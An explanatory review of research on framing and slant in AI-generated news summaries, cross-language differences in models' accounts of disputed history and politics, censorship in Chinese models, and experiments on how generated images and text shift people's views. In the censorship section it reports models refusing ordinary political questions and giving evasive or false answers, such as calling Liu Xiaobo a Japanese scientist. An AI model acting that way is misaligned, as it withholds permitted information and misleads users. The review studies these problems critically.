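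Systems fine-tuned on XSum framed less than the versions without this training, by 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This makes sense because they had learned from the kind of BBC summary used as the baseline. Training on summaries from other news outlets might not have the same effect.

Length may account for a little of the gap between models and people, because a longer text has more room for a loaded phrase. Framed texts averaged 147 words and the others averaged 83. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length explains less than 4% of the variation.

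A more important limitation is that the study compares the models' summaries with human summaries, not with the articles. If the BBC's article had described a growing scandal, the system's summary would have been closer to the source than the human one. The results therefore show that large models' summaries contain framing more often than the BBC's do, but not how much of that framing the models added.

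### Comparing a summary with its source

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with their sources. Four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small Llama models, summarised 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled every source and summary positive, neutral or negative. A summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases overall, and in 22% to 26% for the interviews, depending on the model.

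This study measures framing only by tone, so it would miss a summary that shifted blame from one side to the other in equally negative language. Most of the changes in tone were modest. Between 9% and 13% of the interview summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. Fewer than 1% switched between positive and negative.

Some of these changes could be labelling errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, so 22% is probably too high. The model matched the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews 92% of the time, but the team didn't test it on interviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of pairs would receive different labels even if no summary changed the tone. The effect should be smaller in practice, because a source and its summary are similar and the judge will often mislabel both in the same way.

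The team also tested whether summaries favoured the start of the source. They divided each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than to the middle third. This happened in 5.94% of cases overall and in 4% to 6% of the interviews.

This may not measure neglect of the middle of an interview. When the team made Llama 3 8B give each third of an interview about equal space, the share of biased summaries rose from 4% to 9%. One possible reason is that broadcast interviews often open with an introduction that mentions all the main points, so a good summary of the whole interview would resemble the opening.

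### Summaries in current browsers

All the models in these two studies are now old. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested products that people use. They had the summary tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarise 13,777 political articles in February and March 2026. The articles came from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. GPT-5.2 then rated the political slant, anger and fear in each article and its three summaries.

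The summaries were usually calmer than the articles. On average, 56% of the angry articles received a less angry summary, while only 2% of the articles without anger received an angry one. About 31% of articles with a political slant received a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one.

The results differed widely between browsers. Of the articles, 61% were politically neutral, compared with 75% of the summaries in Edge, 68% in Chrome and 63% in Comet. Comet softened about a fifth of the slanted articles, but it also gave a slant to some of the neutral ones, which were more numerous, so the overall balance hardly changed.

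Edge softened 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, a difference that didn't appear in the other two browsers. All three browsers softened praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% against 23% on average), but softened praise and criticism of Democrats at nearly equal rates. After reading a sample of 20 articles, the team suggested that articles often praise through selective quotation and emphasis, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is often the article's main content. This may explain part of the asymmetry, but Edge also seems to treat some articles differently. It introduced its summaries of pro-Republican articles as "neutral" 6.6% of the time, compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones.

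Fear was the main exception to the calming effect. Summaries reduced it in 21% of the articles that contained it and added it to 12% of those that didn't. They mostly added fear through compression, by stating a threat or criticism directly and dropping the hedges and context around it. In one case, the fear rating rose because the summaries put events in chronological order, which is a reasonable choice. The article opened with the news that a fire was under control and then described how it started, while the summaries began with the outbreak.

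The labels for emotion and slant are only moderately accurate. In a check of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2's labels matched a human annotator's 80% of the time for slant and anger, and 74% for fear. The study also had no human summaries for comparison. Short texts have less room for angry sentences, so human summaries would probably show some of the same calming. The most partisan sites may also be missing from the data, since the browsers consistently declined to summarise Breitbart and ZeroHedge.

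Xia and colleagues' study and *Frame In, Frame Out* use very different baselines, so their results can seem contradictory. A model summarising a fierce opinion article has plenty of anger to remove, while a model whose summary is compared with a restrained BBC sentence can easily add more interpretation than the BBC did. The two studies also measure different things, since a summary can frame a story without favouring any party, as "growing scandal" does with the meat story.

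Removing emphasis can also distort a story. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) counts the loss of a journalist's morally charged words as a failure of the summary, because those words convey a judgment about the people and events. Whether a calmer summary is better therefore depends on whether the reader wants only the facts or also the journalist's judgment of them.

### No consistent political direction

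*When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used 20,344 articles on five disputed issues in US politics and found that several well-known models' summaries leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control. Later studies don't show a consistent direction. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised sets of articles with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. About half or slightly more of the output from Llama 3 models leaned right, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left and the largest leaned centre-right. The study's benchmark was an even split between left, centre and right, which is debatable because a good summary of a balanced set should arguably always land in the centre.

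*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' "neutral" summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. The models differed in how closely their summaries resembled each side's coverage.

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for faithful summaries of 1,000 articles, again balanced between left, centre and right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the political leaning of each summary. For summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini itself, the label matched the article's only 41% to 44% of the time, and most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre.

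Much of this large apparent loss of perspective may come from the judge's labelling errors. When Gemini labelled a separate set of 12,000 full articles, its kappa with the original labels was 0.205, which means about 47% agreement with three equally common labels. A perfect copy of each article might therefore have scored only a few points higher than the summaries did. The study gives stronger evidence that models overuse the label "centre" than that their summaries shift articles towards the centre.

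### Detecting a frame and naming it

Pastorino and Moosavi's jury only had to decide whether a summary was framed. Naming the frame is harder. The best-known set of categories comes from the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of US news articles that students labelled with one of 15 main frames, including "other". The table lists five of these frames, with invented headlines about a new shelter for migrants.

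| Frame | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Costs, benefits and other financial effects | Shelter to cost city $4 million a year |
| Security and defence | Threats to a person, community or nation | Neighbours of shelter call for more police |
| Fairness and equality | How rights, duties and resources are shared out | Migrants get beds while local families wait |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | Specific policies meant to solve a problem | Would shelters work better than hotel rooms? |
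| Political | Politicians, elections and lobbying | Shelter vote could decide mayor's race |

All five headlines could appear above the same facts. A real article may contain several of these frames, which makes it hard to choose the main one. The original coders worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label.

Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B on 700 of the corpus's immigration articles, 50 for each frame except "other". When the model reasoned in fixed steps, it chose the corpus's label 36% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. Many of its errors confused similar frames. For example, it labelled 17 of the 50 "policy prescription" articles as "political".

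People also disagreed with the corpus's labels. Ten annotators each read ten of the texts, and as a group they chose three to six different frames for each text. For one text, nobody chose the corpus's label. A model that scores 36% may therefore be giving a defensible answer much more often than that.

Larger models are better at identifying frames but still have trouble with the ones that people find hard. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Hasegawa Smith and colleagues (2025) identified seven frames in US news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers marked which frames appeared in each of 100 articles, discussed their disagreements and marked the articles again. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between the two researchers in each round, and between Claude Sonnet 4 and one researcher's final labels.

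| Frame | People, before discussion | People, after discussion | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and stigmatising name | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Human-interest stories | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Global relations | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Epidemic preparedness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Average of all seven frames | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.63 |

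Claude was excellent on the debate about the name "monkeypox", which is hard to discuss without using recognisable words. It did much worse on preparedness, where a coder has to infer what level of response the article presents as appropriate.

Kunjar and colleagues' conclusion that people outperformed every model holds for the second round, but the two people had just agreed on what the frames meant, and one of them supplied the answer key. Before that discussion, they agreed with each other slightly less than Claude agreed with the final labels. Models seem to lack a good substitute for the discussion, since neither further training nor human feedback improved the smaller Llama model as much.

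In studies of stance, meaning the attitude a text takes towards its subject, a model's score depends heavily on the labels it is compared with. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77, while the small model phi-4 reached only 0.58 and 0.62 with them. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), on a measles outbreak in Bangladesh, the two coders agreed at only 0.48, but an LLM reached 0.89 against the final labels. A third analyst had settled all 67 disagreements by applying the written rules strictly, and a model may follow clear rules more consistently than people do. The LLM still missed about 17% of the items that blamed someone.

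The type of framing matters as well as the rules. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) made the framing changes deliberately so that the right answers were known. Liu used one model to produce 540 altered versions of 60 news articles, keeping the facts the same. Some versions had more loaded wording, some made a person or group more or less prominent in the grammar, and some presented the information in a different order. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, then had to identify the type of change and whether it favoured the main person or group in the story.

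DeepSeek and Qwen got both right for about 13% of all articles, and Kimi for 31%. But Kimi also reported framing in 75% of the unaltered articles, compared with 17% for DeepSeek and 25% for Qwen. All three were best at spotting loaded words. An LLM judge is therefore more likely to notice "growing scandal" than a fire story told in a different order, so audits that rely on such judges probably undercount framing created by reordering a story.

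Liu also asked the models to rewrite the altered articles neutrally. They reversed only 4% to 7% of the changes, and 1% to 4% of the changes to the order. Recognising the type and direction of the framing raised the combined figure only from 4.9% to 7.1%. But the models never saw the original articles, and there is usually more than one fair way to order a story, so a neutral rewrite could still fail to restore the original.

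## How accounts of disputed events vary with language and developer

Russians honour Alexander Popov with an annual Radio Day, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio. An auditor can check a news summary against the original article, but a chatbot's answer about who invented the radio has no single source, and the accounts behind it conflict. Researchers therefore compare answers to the same question, either from one model in several languages or from several developers' models.

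| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes all at once |
|---|---|---|
| One model, several languages | The model and its developer | The exact meaning of the translated question, the training text in that language, any tuning or filters for that language |
| Several developers, one wording | The question and its language | Training text, post-training, filters, the laws each developer must follow |

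If a chatbot describes a politician more warmly in Russian than in English, the reason could be that Russian websites praise the politician more, that the translated question sounds friendlier, or that the developer tuned the model differently for Russian. Differences between companies can't explain it, since both descriptions come from the same chatbot. If a Russian model is warmer than an American one when both get the same English question, the reason could be almost any difference between the two models, but not translation.

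### Who invented the radio

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Some prompts were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others offered two candidates. Each model answered every prompt five times in June 2026, which gave 75,896 usable answers.

A language model then recorded which inventors each answer mentioned. A model from another developer repeated this for the answers from nine of the 11 models, and the two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95), though no person checked them. The table shows how often answers mentioned some of the inventors.

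| Inventor | Associated language | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% |
| Choe Yun-ui (printing) | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

The Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer in every language, while mentions of less famous inventors depended much more on the language of the question. After adjusting for answer length, fame and other factors, asking in the language associated with an inventor raised the odds of a mention by 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into 64%. For open questions alone, the odds tripled. The table probably understates the difference for open questions, because a prompt that names Popov as a candidate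 usually gets an answer that mentions him, whatever the language.

Only 4.6% of answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor. The rate was highest for insulin, at 24%, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is more famous than his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. For the radio it was 0.8%, even though about half of the answers in languages other than Russian left out Popov. An answer can therefore mention a dispute and still omit one side's main candidate.

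Inventors with more statues, stamps and holidays in their honour gained more when the question was in their own language. But Choe Yun-ui, for whom the team found no such honours, still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained little of the effect. The models nearly always answered in the language of the question, so the study can't show whether the language of the question or that of the answer matters. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help to separate the two.

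### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in 112 languages, ten times each. The statements came in pairs. One said that Russia invaded mainly out of concern for its security, for example, and its partner said that Russia invaded mainly to dominate Ukraine. The score for each language is

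balance = mean agreement with pro-Russian statements − mean agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

If a model's average agreement is 20 out of 100 with the Russian side and 80 with the Ukrainian side, the balance is −60.

The average balance for the three models favoured Ukraine in every language. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. It was closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3.

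Chupilkin then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The link with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38. The three models ranked the countries fairly similarly, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.76.

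Models' poor grasp of some languages could produce part of this pattern. A model that couldn't understand the statements at all would probably agree about equally with both sides, giving a balance near zero, which on this scale looks like a shift towards Russia. Sango and some of the other languages at that end of the range have very little text online. Poor comprehension can't explain the results for Russian or Mandarin, which models handle well. Differences in translation might explain some of those results, since only automatic checks confirmed that the translated statements kept their meaning.

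Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data. But ordinary journalism and online discussion would also differ between countries in this way, and he didn't trace any answer to its source.

### Disputes in Romanian history

Some apparent differences between languages are due to chance. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models answered yes or no, gave a rating from 1 to 10, and wrote a short essay. The study ran the test four times with the same settings. The yes-or-no answer stayed the same in all four runs for 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian.

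A few differences were too large to be random. The researchers measured how well the answers in each language agreed with the most common answer across all models and languages. In every language, agreement was nearly perfect that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for crimes during the Holocaust in Romania. On whether Transylvania was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918, agreement in Hungarian was only 0.38, which would be five of the 13 models. On whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable", agreement in Russian was 0.15, which would be two models.

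Both statements depend heavily on one word. The Hungarian census of 1910 found that slightly more than half of Transylvania's people spoke Romanian, so the answer depends on whether a small majority counts as "predominantly". A slightly stronger or weaker word in translation could change a model's answer even if its account of the history stayed the same.

### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether text in one language can shift a model's answers. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched news written or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

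The team then gave a small Llama 2 model extra pretraining on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model answered questions about China, asked in Chinese, more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. The scripted articles had weaker effects on answers in other languages.

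Commercial models can describe a government more favourably in one language than in another. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the answer more favourable to China's government. They chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question wasn't about China. In a test of 37 countries, models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This last result could arise without state propaganda in the training data, because a free press also publishes more criticism.

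### Descriptions of 3,991 political figures

Earlier studies of models' politics mostly used questionnaires, whose results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) instead had 19 models write open-ended descriptions of political figures. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, and the published version uses answers from November and December of that year.

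Buyl and colleagues' 2024 preprint illustrates the method with Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about US surveillance. The researchers first prompted a model with "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, attributed it to "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude chose "neutral" for its own description. The preprint calls this rating a moral assessment.

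The researchers repeated this for 3,991 people, mostly politicians but also activists, soldiers, writers and others, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They checked each description against Wikipedia to make sure the model hadn't confused the person with someone else.

To find patterns, the study used a language model to tag people with the causes they supported or opposed, such as the European Union or minority rights. It converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged each model's ratings for each of the 61 tags. If a model's descriptions of three supporters of the EU score 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its average for that tag is 0.75. A high average may only reflect that these people have good reputations everywhere, so the study considers only whether one model's average is higher or lower than another's.

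Western models described supporters of equality, human rights and minority groups more favourably than models from Arab countries did. The language of the prompt had a similar effect. Descriptions in English, French and Spanish resembled one another, while those in Russian were more critical of the West. The differences were largest when models wrote in the main language of their developer's country. US models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

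These regional averages don't fully separate the effect of the developer from that of the language. For example, the Russian models wrote only in Russian and English, while several Western models wrote in all six languages. The Arab average also covers only two models, Jais and Silma, so it is weak evidence of what other developers in the region might build.

Buyl and colleagues compared models from the same country in a single language, English for the US models and Chinese for the Chinese ones, so language does not explain the differences between them. Among the US models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated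 with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model was more favourable to supporters of central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at international users and Baidu at Chinese ones.

A weakness of the method is that each model rated its own text. If two models wrote identical descriptions of Snowden, but one rated its description neutral and the other positive, the study would record a difference that isn't in the descriptions. Buyl and colleagues treat both the description and the rating as part of a model's position, but having one judge rate all the descriptions would show how much of the difference is in the text. The title also claims more than the study can prove, as the researchers say they didn't identify the causes of the differences.

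### Choosing between two national accounts

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 109 historical events. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and two accounts, each from the viewpoint of a different country involved. The models had to choose the correct account, or say that both were equally correct or both wrong.

A preference for the developer's own country does not explain why Russia's GigaChat favoured the United States over China. It chose the US account 71% of the time, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. China's Qwen2.5 chose the US account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and its most common answer was that both were equally correct. These percentages come from only 14 events, with three answers for each.

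The study's results don't show whether the models favoured a country or the better account. Language models drafted some of the accounts, which the researchers then edited, and one side's version may have been more accurate or more persuasive. When the accounts were labelled with the countries' names, GigaChat chose the US account 14% of the time, down from 71%, and judged both equally correct 62% of the time, up from 14%. When the researchers attached each label to the wrong account, GPT-4o-mini rejected both accounts 43% of the time, up from 0% without labels. The models therefore responded to the content as well as to the names.

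### Training text or later tuning

Comparing finished models can't show when in training a national leaning appeared. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They varied which country played each role, so a model couldn't appear to favour China just because China was usually the victim.

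Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards favoured it with odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's home country. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. However, if each model had an even chance of moving either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

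The study is good evidence that post-training can create a national leaning, at least in Qwen. It doesn't show that the pretraining text is neutral, because a model that hasn't learned to answer questions may have associations that a multiple-choice test misses. Waight and colleagues showed that pretraining text can also shift answers, so both stages probably matter. A shift during post-training also doesn't prove that the developer wanted it, since tuning can enlarge a small preference among raters.

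### When a difference is an error

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a difference between two models doesn't show that either is wrong. Buyl and colleagues accept this. They argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and political idea, so they describe the differences without calling them biases.

That is reasonable for judgements about Snowden, but not for every question about a political figure. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and a model that describes him as a Japanese scientist is wrong even if many other models say the same. For settled facts like this, auditors should compare answers with the historical record, because models can share an error.

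When informed people disagree, a better test is whether the answer gives the main positions and the evidence for each, in every language. The answers about inventions did fairly well at acknowledging disputes but less well at mentioning the same candidates across languages. Some variation is useful. A Russian student may have good reason to hear more about Popov, as long as the answer doesn't leave out Marconi.

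Many statements mix fact and judgement. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a fact, but its main motive is a matter of interpretation. In each of Chupilkin's pairs, one statement may be better supported than the other, so a balance of zero isn't the right target. Likewise, the halfway point between two governments' accounts isn't automatically fair.

### Refusals and omissions under Chinese censorship

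China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate for a model from outside China was 2.8%.

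*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, where it answers evasively. Soft censorship is closer to framing, and users are less likely to notice it. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to the law, without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer falsely described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek, the newest Chinese model in the study, had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, at about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China, so model weakness may not fully explain such errors.

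Pan and Xu also tested whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign developers was much larger. That gap shrank on less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only one of the Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, although its academic origins might also explain that. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

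Some of the blocking may happen outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, reports that DeepSeek's service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that R1's censorship carries over to other models trained on its outputs, so filters in DeepSeek's service can't be the only cause.

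In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual pairs to rule out general caution as the explanation for refusals. They kept a political request the same and changed only whether it concerned China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the request when it concerned China. They also refused more often to help organise collective action than to express political opinions, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left much criticism of the government online.

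When asked in Chinese, models refused less often and deflected more, so an audit that counted only refusals would miss some of what they withheld from Chinese speakers.

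## What generated portrayals do to the people who see them

An audit can show that a generator draws nine male managers for every female one, but finding out whether the pictures change how viewers think about managers requires an experiment on people. The pictures may have no effect if viewers already hold the stereotype or pay no attention to them.

In the usual design, researchers randomly assign participants to see different portrayals and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and earlier beliefs, so a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the portrayals. If people who saw stereotyped pictures give more stereotyped answers than people who saw balanced ones, the stereotyped pictures may have strengthened the belief, or the balanced ones may have weakened it. Researchers can tell these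 effects apart by adding a third group that sees nothing relevant.

### Two and a half minutes of financial managers

In an early study, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 100 headshots of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. They then had 100 people each complete 100 rounds of a task. In each round, participants saw photographs of six people, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager.

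Half of the participants next viewed the generated managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in another 100 rounds. The other half viewed fractals, which are abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the original task. The group shown the managers chose a White man 32.4% of the time before viewing them and 38.2% after. In the fractal group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Viewing the managers therefore raised the share by about 7 percentage points relative to the fractal group, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 13. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the effect.

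The exposure lasted two and a half minutes in total, and participants took the second test immediately afterwards. Nobody tested them again, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

The task is also a poor measure of what people believe about the profession. Someone who thinks White men hold 30% of these jobs, more than any other group, could sensibly click on a White man every time. The pictures may have changed how participants chose among the six faces without changing their estimate of who does the job. Some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, since they knew they were seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers.

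### Estimates, reaction times and first impressions

Asking people for a percentage avoids the first of these problems. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, showed participants six generated pictures. Depending on the experiment, they then asked participants to estimate the share of people in an occupation who are White or who are men, the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards, or the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. Some participants saw a uniform set, such as six male accountants, and others saw a varied one. For each question, a separate group of 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

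The varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions. The uniform pictures raised them on three, but had no significant effect on estimates of how many people in an occupation are White. AlDahoul and colleagues count every lower estimate as less biased, which is right only if people's estimates were too high to begin with. The effects were probably also larger than they would be in ordinary viewing, because participants had to describe each picture before giving an estimate, including the trait in question, such as the man's facial hair.

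The most informative null result comes from *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), in which Sim, Brigham and colleagues ran three studies with 1,881 people, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list that included 12 occupations and received four pictures for each. Depending on the group, all four pictures matched the gender stereotype for the job, at least three did, exactly two did, or none did. A comparison group saw only objects such as books and DVDs.

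After viewing pictures, participants took an Implicit Association Test, which measured whether they sorted words faster when words for men and words for brilliance shared a key. People who had seen the stereotyped pictures scored no higher than people who had seen the objects. Counter-stereotypical pictures lowered the scores, but pictures split evenly between men and women did not.

The counter-stereotypical pictures produced a change, so the test could evidently detect one. Sim and colleagues suggest that a brief exposure may not be enough to strengthen an already strong association. This is plausible, since participants saw only 48 pictures of workers. Stereotyped pictures might still help keep the association strong over the years, but an experiment this short couldn't detect that.

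Generated text did increase stereotyping in a different kind of task. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people formed first impressions of characters with the help of recommendations from GPT-3.5. Recommendations that used stereotypical traits made the impressions more stereotyped than they were at baseline, and counter-stereotypical recommendations reversed the baseline bias. Sim and colleagues' result may differ because of the task. Participants who know almost nothing about a character have good reason to use any description they are given, whereas a picture of a physicist provides no direct evidence about whether men are brilliant.

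### Picking from the pictures on offer

A generator can also affect which pictures circulate, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Many image tools offer several pictures, and the user picks one. If three out of four are stereotyped, a user who picks at random will choose a stereotyped one 75% of the time.

Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied how people select AI-generated content, using 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and five experiments on 2,994 US adults. People were more likely to select stereotyped content when more of it was available. Their existing biases also influenced their selections, so random picking doesn't fully explain the result. A selected picture may then be used in an advertisement or a lesson, where other people see it.

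### One-sided news and political conversations

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice framing. They took a news article about local emergency managers who no longer count on FEMA, the US disaster agency, and used ChatGPT and Grok to rewrite it in four versions. Each version was either neutral or highly emotional in tone, and either balanced or one-sided. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

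Readers' ratings of bias and trust hardly varied between versions of the article. On a seven-point scale, perceived bias averaged 5.00 for the original and between 4.80 and 5.36 for the rewritten versions. When asked whether the arguments favoured one side, readers gave the balanced and one-sided versions the same average score, 5.40. Tone did affect readers' emotions. Disgust rose from 2.62 out of 5 for the original to 3.36 for both emotional versions, and anxiety also rose. These versions were deliberately extreme, whereas the browser summaries of political news were more often calmer than their sources.

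The flat ratings may mean that readers can't notice an omission when they haven't seen the full story, which would be worrying because much framing works by omission. They could also come from careless participants. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were off-topic, copied, incoherent or otherwise unusable, but kept the same people's ratings. The experiment also used a single article and asked readers to judge that article, so it doesn't show whether the one-sided versions changed anyone's opinion of FEMA.

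*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which US voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. On average, their attitudes moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The researchers describe this effect as at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising.

The average combines two kinds of conversation. In some, the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side, which moved attitudes by more than 10 points compared with the uninstructed conversations. In the uninstructed conversations, they found no persuasive effect. This null result is stronger than most because the researchers had decided in advance what the smallest meaningful effect would be, and the confidence interval excluded it.

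The result suggests that the slant in a model's ordinary answers has little immediate effect on opinions about public policy. The result may not apply to subjects people have no opinion about yet. A voter has probably heard many arguments about gun control, but a student who asks who invented the radio may never have heard of Popov or Marconi.

### One session and years of use

All these experiments measured effects after a short exposure, mostly in participants recruited online and required by the task to pay attention. In daily life, people scroll past generated pictures while thinking about something else, which should weaken the effect of each picture. They also see far more of them, along with photographs, films and real colleagues that may support or contradict the stereotype. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of pictures a person sees in a year would therefore be meaningless.

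Some evidence suggests that repetition matters within a session. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and after each judgement they saw the answer of an AI that said "sad" too often. The share of "sad" judgements among their own first answers rose gradually, from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. But this difficult perceptual task, with 300 rounds of feedback, is quite unlike seeing an occasional picture of a doctor.

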